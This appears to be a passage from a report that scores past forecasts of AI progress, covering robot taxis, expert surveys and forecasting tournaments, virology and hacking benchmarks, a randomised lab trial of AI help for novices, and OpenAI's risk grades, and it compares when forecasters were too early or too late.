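Brooks was at the pessimistic extreme. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated forecasts and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are in the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right, since they fail only if the event happens sooner. He still deserves credit, because many readers at the time thought his dates absurdly late, and most have held. He said that robot taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025, and Waymo was in five at the end of that year. He also said they would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028, which still looks safe.

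His clearest mistake concerns the service that matters most to passengers, a driverless taxi with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points. He forecast that it would come no earlier than 2032, even in a limited part of one major city. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, which makes his timing error about −8 years. Brooks concedes that Waymo's service "looks and feels like this", but he doesn't mark the forecast as wrong, because the service relies on remote staff and the car sometimes stops only a short walk from his house. The second reason has some merit, since he did write "arbitrary", but neither makes the forecast correct.

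A smaller forecast shows why it helps to keep the original text. Brooks expected the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a major city no earlier than a given year. His 2021 review gives that year as 2022 and his 2026 review gives it as 2021, although he says he has never altered the dates. The discrepancy makes little difference here, since Chandler is a suburb and San Francisco came later, but a year can decide whether a forecast counts as correct.

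Of the forecasters who named a single date, Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who advised Google's car project in its early years, came closest. At a London conference in 2013, somebody asked him when robot taxis would arrive there, and he answered 22 June 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), which he wrote shortly before that day, he admits that the exact date was a joke but says he really expected them around that year. By then, three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start.

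Templeton calls this forecast "impossibly spot on". It was very good about when the cars would be ready, but the company is still waiting for permission to start service. The forecast was also about London, which is years behind the first American cities. If the question had been about robot taxis anywhere in the world, the same answer would have been more than five years too late.

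## What surveys and tournaments predicted for specific tasks

Templeton's predicted date for London and Musk's many predicted dates are well known partly because of how they turned out. Surveys avoid this selection bias because researchers write the questions before anyone knows the answers.

### What the researchers had to estimate in 2016

Grace and colleagues sent their 2016 survey to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each of the 32 tasks in the survey had at least 24 respondents.

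Some respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. People who name years consistently predict earlier dates, although the two versions should lead to the same ones. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. A task's median is the date when the average curve reaches 50%.

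"Feasible" meant that one of the labs with the most money and computing power could build the system in less than a year if it tried. This definition is reasonable because labs may never attempt some tasks, but it makes the forecasts hard to score, since the lack of a public success is only weak evidence that a task isn't feasible. The researchers' median forecast for beating the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, was 2019. No program had done it by January 2022. Most winners of the game's annual programming contest came from university labs with modest computers, so a large company might have managed it, though the organisers doubted that.

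### From "feasible" to "achieved and made public"

Zhang and colleagues repeated many of the questions in 2019, but asked when each task would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be feasible. Nobody can achieve a task before it is feasible, so a researcher whose views had not changed should have given a later date. The median forecast did move later, from 2019 to 2021 for Angry Birds and from 2024 to 2026 for handling a bank's telephone calls.

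Forecasts for three difficult tasks moved earlier by 15 years or more: writing a bestselling novel, proving publishable theorems and matching the best students in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates. A stricter criterion should have made the forecasts later, so this suggests that researchers had become more optimistic about these tasks.

The evidence for a general shift is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that 13 of 18 tasks moved earlier, but they combined the answers in a new way, describing each person's curve by two numbers and taking the median of each number across the group. Their appendix shows that only seven of the 18 moved earlier under the original method, so a shift of a year or two in such a survey means little.

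### Two achieved, 3.92 expected

Zhang and colleagues also checked how many tasks had been achieved by 1 January 2022. The number of tasks a group expects to be achieved is the sum of the probabilities it gives them. For example, a group that gives three tasks chances of 80%, 50% and 10% expects 1.4 of them to be achieved.

| Survey | Tasks expected by January 2022 | 95% range | Tasks achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
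| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

Neither group's total differed significantly from the outcome. The comparison was slightly unfair to the 2016 group, which had forecast feasibility rather than public success. The test was also easy to pass, since any result from one to seven would have been acceptable.

A forecast total can be accurate even when the individual forecasts are far off, because the errors can cancel out. A forecaster who gives 10% to something that happens and 90% to something that doesn't has a perfect total, but a Brier score of 0.81 on each question. Something similar happened with the 2016 group's forecasts. The two successes were poker, where Pluribus beat top professionals in July 2019, and Atari games, where DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark in March 2020. By Zhang and colleagues' method, the group's median forecast for Atari was 2033,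 with less than a 25% chance of success before 2027. The group also thought Angry Birds, which was not one of the successes, would probably be solved by late 2020.

The Atari error was probably smaller than those 13 years. The original method puts the median at 2025. The typical respondent who named years chose ten years for a 50% chance, and the typical respondent who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 50%, so both answers point to 2026. The later date seems to come mostly from how the curves were combined, and five or six years is a fairer estimate of the error, though still a large one for a ten-year forecast. The 2019 group answered about six months before DeepMind's announcement and still expected to wait about three or four more years.

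### Twenty tasks due by the summer of 2026

In 2016 the researchers expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in June 2026. On a rough count, 12 of those 20 predictions have clearly come true: poker, Atari, amateur-level translation, school history essays, reading aloud like an actor, transcribing noisy speech, writing simple Python programs, three kinds of question answering and two kinds of image recognition.

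Two forecasts about manual tasks seem to have been wrong. The median forecasts were 2022 for a robot folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, and 2024 for general-purpose robot hardware assembling any LEGO set. No robot appears to have met either standard.

The other six are difficult to settle, usually because nobody has run the exact test. The question about the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, required beating the very best players. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019 but did not beat the very best. Depending on how these six are settled, the researchers were right about 12 to 18 of the 20 tasks.

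Their predictions were much less accurate for some of the tasks they thought were decades away. The table gives medians calculated by the original method, along with the median for truck driving, which came from a separate question about a job.

| Task | 2016 median | 2019 median | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Not asked | Not yet due |
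| Write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | 2034 | Unclear |
| Match the best students in the Putnam | 2050 | 2031 | Achieved in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of them too | 2059 | 2041 | First part achieved |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so a strict judge might discount the result. Even if the date were a year later, the timing error would still be about −24 years for the 2016 group and about −5 years for the 2019 group.

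AI systems can now prove theorems that leading journals would publish, more than 30 years earlier than the median forecast from 2016. But the forecast question also required the system to come up with the theorems, and most of the well-known results solve problems that mathematicians had already posed. The forecast was far too pessimistic about proving theorems, but it is unclear whether it was also too pessimistic about coming up with them.

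The novel-writing task shows how much the wording matters. The 2016 version required only a novel "good enough" for the bestseller list, which nobody can verify without publishing it, while the 2019 version required the novel to reach the list. No novel openly credited to an AI system appears to have reached it, but a publisher might prefer not to disclose that an AI wrote a book, and sales also depend on fame and marketing.

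The forecast for truck driving has another year to run, until the end of 2027. In May 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without anyone in the driver's seat, though it soon put an observer back there at the truck maker's request. The survey asked about the whole occupation, which includes driving on city streets, at loading docks and in bad weather as well as on motorways. Machines probably won't do all of that better and more cheaply than people by the deadline, so the forecast was probably too early.

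These comparisons are biased because the only distant forecasts that can be scored so far are those that were too pessimistic. If something forecast for 2050 has already happened, the forecast was too pessimistic, but nobody can show that a forecast for 2050 was too optimistic until that year. The 2016 survey had 12 tasks with medians more than ten years away, and several of those may still happen later than forecast.

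### One year's movement after ChatGPT

Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers replied in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for 11, and the average change was only one year. The forecast for writing a bestselling novel moved most, by about six years among respondents who named years. The forecasts for truck driving and theorem proving hardly moved.

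The 2023 survey added seven tasks. Researchers gave AI at least an even chance of building a website that takes payments, from scratch and without help, by 2028. Coding agents can already do this. They expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the use of AI in November 2026, three years after the survey. The survey's wording allowed no human help after the initial request, so whether the proof strictly qualifies depends on how much people contributed, but it at least comes very close.

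The survey also found a large gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years sooner than in the 2022 survey. For every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. They suggest that some people may have taken the question about occupations to mean adoption, although respondents were asked to consider only feasibility. Before answering it, respondents also had to think about particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, which may have made them more cautious. A forecast for "all human work" could therefore change by decades depending on which question a journalist quotes.

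### Experts against superforecasters

Surveys mostly record quick opinions, since a researcher who spends 15 minutes on a questionnaire has little time to look anything up. A tournament gives people more time and a reason to be accurate. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They included experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

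By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in four of the AI questions:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
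| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier scores for that question are:

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Both scores are terrible, since an answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. They also understate how much the two groups disagreed, because squared errors barely distinguish one very low probability from another. The experts thought the gold medal nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, and the difference between 1 chance in 12 and 1 in 43 could matter a lot to somebody deciding whether to prepare for an event.

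Across all the resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare disasters that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

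The institute also could not use accuracy on these questions to judge who was right about the longer-term risks, because the more accurate participants were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as the others.

### How much four test results can show

The four AI results are all test scores. In this report's other cases, machines most often exceeded forecasts at the stage of matching humans on tests. Laboratories can practise for a known test, mark the answers automatically and try again the same afternoon. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on MATH could still overestimate its progress in hospitals.

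The tournament offers some evidence of this from climate technology, where the same participants were too optimistic about projects that somebody had to build and pay for. In 2024 machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. So the participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, and the experts, whose AI forecasts had been closer than the superforecasters', were further off on both climate questions.

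The four results also overlap as evidence, because a better language model tends to raise all the scores at once. Even the olympiad medal was less of a separate surprise than it seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* treats the success of Google's Deep Think system as realising potential that earlier models already had. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the olympiad, solved one problem of medium difficulty in four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones.

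If the results were independent, the superforecasters' four probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to about 1 in 500. That would be devastating for the superforecasters. But if one advance was likely to produce all four results together, the joint probability could be as high as the lowest of the four, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The same problem affects an average score. For n questions with a correlation of r between each pair, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative is

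n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Assuming a correlation of 0.7, which is only a guess, the four questions are equivalent to 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3, independent questions. The tournament therefore gives good evidence that both experts and superforecasters underestimated language models between 2022 and 2025. It gives much weaker evidence that they would underestimate the next technology, or that experts are generally better than superforecasters at forecasting AI.

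The tournament's next questions will be resolved in 2030. Some concern the economy, including how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work, and how much of America's output comes from software and information services. These will test forecasts about the later stages, which the first 38 questions hardly covered for AI. Another question depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

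## Virology and hacking: forecasts of dangerous capabilities that can already be scored

Two forecasts about AI and biology could be checked within a few months of each other in 2025, and the first underestimated AI while the second overestimated it. Forecasters expected AI to need at least five more years to match a top team of virologists on a written test, but it took a few months. They also expected AI to more than double the share of novices who could complete a set of laboratory tasks, but it made no measurable difference.

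### A written test for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 virologists, who drew many of the questions from problems in their own experiments, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). Many questions include an image, and the writers tried to choose problems that a search engine wouldn't solve. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick all of the true ones and only those. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

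Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, scored 43.8%. On the questions each expert had answered, o3 did better than about 95% of the experts. GPT-4o, available since May 2024, did better than 53% of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. That is much harder than outperforming the average virologist, because team members can fill gaps in each other's knowledge and only the best team counts. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared models with teams of virologists and found that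 o3 already matched the best team. The median forecast was therefore at least five years too late, though it was made only months earlier.

These forecasters had less information than the participants in the 2022 tournament, who could look up how well models had already done on MATH. The first scores on the virology test came out in April 2025, after the forecasters had answered. GPT-4o was almost a year old by then, so a model that could beat the typical virologist had probably been available throughout the survey, and part of the forecasters' mistake was about what AI could already do.

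### From 0.3% to 1.5%

The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the best team on the virology test.

Even though o3 had matched the team, the experts may not now put the risk at 1.5%, because that figure fits poorly with another of their answers. Their median was slightly lower, 1.25%, when they assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That world is surely more dangerous than one in which a chatbot does well on an exam. Perhaps the experts took a high score as a sign that AI would be very capable at everything else in biology too. They may also have found it hard to tell such small probabilities apart, as most people do.

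A second survey gives another reason. In the second half of 2025, when o3's result was already public, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a slightly broader kind of outbreak was in 2028, one that caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was again 0.3%. These were different people, so individuals may not have changed their minds, but as a group they did not treat the test result as a five-fold increase in danger. Their answers also varied widely, with a quarter saying 0.005% or less and another quarter saying 1% or more.

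The outcome will do little to settle who was right. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, a forecaster who said 0.3% will have given that outcome a 99.7% chance, and one who said 1.5% will have given it a 98.5% chance. Forecasts about what AI can do are much easier to score than forecasts about what will happen as a result.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

METR (2026) explains that o3's result did not show whether a beginner could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. The non-profit Active Site tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques.

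The study randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use AI and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teacher and no written instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had four hours of training in using such models.

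The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The judges didn't know which participants had used AI. The main outcome was success in the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Succeeded with AI and internet (of 77) |
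|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 | 63 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 42 | 53 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 | 12 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 | 14 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The percentages in the last row are based on only nine people who succeeded. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the two groups would have been level. The result is consistent with AI cutting success on the core tasks by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half (95% confidence interval for the ratio 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

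The other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference was just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

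### What forecasters expected from the trial

The 77 people in the second survey forecast the trial's main outcome before they knew the results. The trial's designers had also needed a forecast to decide how many participants to recruit.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
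| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

(The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.)

The median forecaster in effect expected about 9 people to succeed without AI and 21 with it. Without AI, 5 of 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%, so the first forecast may not have been a mistake. With AI, 4 of 77 succeeded, which implies a true rate of about 2% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was too high.

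The superforecasters were closest on both numbers and the virologists were furthest away, although virologists know far more about laboratory work. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the measure. The virologists' medians imply that AI would make success 1.33 times as likely (40 ÷ 30), while the superforecasters' imply twice as likely (16 ÷ 8). The statistical model's estimate for the core tasks was 1.32. Dividing medians is crude, and the model's estimate is very uncertain. The virologists' main error was to overestimate how well beginners would do with or without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was at first. They may have been right about how much AI would add, which the trial was meant to measure.

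Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also predicted the results of future versions of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

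### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The usual explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by watching and practising. The exit surveys offer some support for this, since both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because it takes careful technique, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI helped most clearly with this task. Assembling DNA ought to suit a language model because it depends more on choosing the right materials and reading genetic sequences. The AI group did slightly worse at it than the internet group, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

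Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. In one example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, and a 2026 model got both right.

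A trial with current models could easily exceed the 7% that forecasters expect if bad advice was the main problem, but 7% may be about right if the main problem was a lack of practical skill. Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with newer models, so the forecast for 2026 will probably remain unscored.

The way participants used the AI may also have held them back. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. A novice who doesn't know which detail matters can't ask about it, and may not recognise a wrong answer. The virology test avoids this difficulty because experts wrote the questions and included the relevant details.

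AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The size of the benefit depended on how closely the test resembled the real work, as it did with the mammography software that did well in reader studies and then failed in clinics.

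### Cybench: 62% forecast, 82% reached

People do most hacking at a computer, so a test of hacking can resemble the real activity more closely than written questions resemble laboratory work. The best-documented forecast of AI's hacking ability comes from an online survey that the website AI Digest ran between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. In the survey, 421 people predicted how AI would progress by the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

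Most of them had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. They expected unusually fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, whereas the researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave 2047 for a similar milestone.

One question was about Cybench, a set of 40 problems from four professional hacking contests in which teams look for flaws that the organisers have deliberately put into programs. Human teams solved all 40, with the fastest times ranging from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The median forecast was that the best AI system would solve 62% of the problems, or roughly 25. The best score was 82%, or roughly 33.

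About half of this error may have come from the survey itself. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 percentage points, which would have given a forecast of 72% if added to 45%.

Epoch AI looked for other reasons in the comments that a few dozen respondents had left. Some thought the problems sounded hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others were predicting what AI companies would publish as well as what models could do, and they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts unwelcome attention.

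As of December 2026, contest problems of this kind are too easy to show the limits of the strongest models. AI systems have found serious weaknesses in widely used software and in cryptography that human experts had missed, and they can work on long technical tasks with little supervision. Developers restrict what their public models will do in this area. The survey had no question about how much damage attackers would do with AI, which would have been much harder to score.

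### The same forecasters on four other tests

The survey asked about four more tests, and the forecasts were more accurate for most of them.

| Test | What the AI system has to do | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Best score for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended research problems in machine learning (an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
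| OSWorld | Simple tasks on an ordinary computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath are not quite as good as their near-perfect match with the results suggests. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and some of the strongest models were never tested, so the true best score may have been higher.

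The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was so close to the actual result largely because many people answered after OpenAI announced, in December 2024, that o3 had scored about 24%. The median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was lower than that, so o3 had passed their forecast for the end of 2025 a year early. People who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers. They made up 275 of the 413 respondents in the organisers' ranking, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

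SWE-bench Verified was the only test on which forecasters expected too much. Respondents pointed out that AI companies compete on this test and feature it in their announcements, and that scores had been rising quickly. Epoch AI considers these arguments sensible and thinks the miss may have been chance. But it also reports that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had run. A forecast of 88% therefore required one model to do better than all of those models combined. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, also predicted too high a score. It forecast 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

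Some of the project's staff took part in the AI Digest survey. They did particularly well on Cybench, but two of them did worst on RE-Bench and a third did worst on SWE-bench Verified, all because they expected too much progress. Someone who expects fast progress on everything will do well on whichever test has the fastest-rising scores, so success on Cybench alone is weak evidence of insight into hacking.

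The respondents also underestimated AI revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Would OpenAI raise its own risk levels?

The survey's last forecasts of dangerous capabilities were about how OpenAI would grade its own models. Under rules it published in 2023, OpenAI graded the risk from its models, before safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Respondents gave the probability that each grade would rise by the end of 2025.

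| Area | Change in grade | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes, by Epoch AI's reading |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Unscored |

OpenAI replaced its rules in April 2025. The new version doesn't cover persuasion, and it replaces the category for all four kinds of weapon with one for biological and chemical risks. Because of the category change, Binksmith and colleagues expected in May to leave the weapons question unresolved. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model seemed to meet the old definition of high risk. A model could meet that definition by giving people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating such a threat.

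Whether the forecasts look accurate depends on whether the weapons question is counted. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 for cybersecurity and about 0.12 for autonomy, an average of 0.14. Including the weapons question, which scored 0.49, raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

Epoch AI thinks the forecast for weapons was low mainly because respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. It compares this with the survey in which experts expected that AI would not pass the virology test until after 2030. But no non-experts took that test with AI's help. In the laboratory trial, which Active Site published a few weeks later, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices.

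OpenAI's decision is easier to reconcile with the trial if the grade reflects caution as well as ability. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as high risk in biology under the new rules. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A company can reasonably do that even while beginners in a laboratory get little benefit from its models. Anyone forecasting the grade therefore had to predict how OpenAI would act under uncertainty, and some respondents had assumed it would prefer to report low risks.

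## Which errors recur across the cases, and what explains them

Like forecasters of dangerous capabilities, forecasters of translation, medicine and driving have been wrong in both directions since 1954. The table compares fifteen of their claims. Timing errors are positive when the forecast date was too early and negative when it was too late.

| Forecaster | Made | Stage and claim | Forecast for | Outcome | Timing error (years) |
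|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, linguist | 1954 | Unsupervised use: translation in several languages | 1959 | Not by 1966 | At least +7 |
| Bar-Hillel, translation researcher | 1962 | Test parity: translating as well as qualified people | Never | Reached for several language pairs by 2024 | Too late |
| Schwartz, physician | 1970 | Wide adoption: computers that extend doctors' thinking | 2000 | 12% of US doctors used AI for diagnosis in 2024 | At least +24 |
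| Kurzweil, inventor | 1999 | Wide adoption: translated phone calls | 2009 | Standard on a popular phone in 2024 | At least +15 |
| Levy and Murnane, economists | 2004 | Demonstration: a left turn across traffic | No date, "hard to imagine" | 2007 | Too late |
| Palmer, Nissan | 2013 | Unsupervised use: cars on sale that drive themselves in cities | 2020 | None at the start of 2026 | At least +6 |
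| Templeton, software entrepreneur | 2013 | Unsupervised use: robot taxis in London | June 2026 | Waiting for permission | Under +1 so far |
| Hinton, AI researcher | 2016 | Test parity: reading scans | 2021 | True of some scans, not of all | At least +5 |
| Hinton | 2016 | Job loss: radiologists | No date | 10% more US radiologists after ten years | Too early so far |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2016 | Test parity: translating like a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 | −1 |
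| The same researchers | 2016 | Test parity: folding laundry like a shop assistant | 2022 | Not yet | At least +4 |
| The same researchers | 2016 | Test parity: the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | −25 |
| Brooks, roboticist | 2018 | Unsupervised use: taxis that go anywhere in part of a city | 2032 or later | 2024 | −8 |
| Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Unsupervised use: a million robot taxis | 2020 | Not yet | At least +6 |
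| Biology experts and superforecasters | 2024–25 | Test parity: matching the best team of virologists | After 2030 | 2025 | −5 or below |

### Stage, length and forecaster

The direction of the errors largely depends on the stage being forecast. Five of the seven claims about demonstrations and test parity were too late, while seven of the eight about unsupervised use, wide adoption and job loss were too early. If the claims were independent, chance would produce a split this lopsided only about 3.5% of the time.

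But the rows are far from independent. Three come from one survey, and language models produced both the Putnam result and the virology result. The whole table reflects only about four separate developments: hand-written rules, networks that read images, driverless cars and language models. Anyone who compiles such a list also already knows how the forecasts turned out, which could bias the selection. Most of the outcomes are American, so a list drawn from China's robot taxis or Europe's screening programmes might look different.

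Three forecasts break the pattern. Hinton's date for reading scans and the researchers' date for folding laundry were too early, although both concern test parity, and Brooks's date for taxis was too late, although it concerns unsupervised use. Laundry may stay an exception for some time, since Brooks now predicts robot hands will still be far worse than human hands in 2036.

Dostert's forecast was wrong in the expected direction, but because the machine failed at the task. Readers in the 1960s found machine translations much less clear than human ones. The later forecasts were wrong because customers took years to trust machines that had already passed a test. Simon's 1957 chess forecast, which was about test parity, was 30 years too early. The test-parity forecasts that set the date too late are all recent, except for Bar-Hillel's "never".

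A forecast's length predicts whether it was too early or too late about as well as the stage does. Nine of the claims made since 2000 have dates. Of the five with dates less than eight years ahead, all but the virology forecast were too early. Of the four with dates at least eight years ahead, three were too late. Sorting by length therefore classifies seven of the nine correctly, and sorting by stage classifies six. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because Musk's one-year forecast could not have been more than a year too late, and the most distant forecasts can't yet be shown to be too early.

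One way round this problem is to compare forecasts that the same people made over the same period. In the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave the four AI test results an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%, yet both groups expected too much of climate technology that had to be built. A later survey also suggests that experts underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

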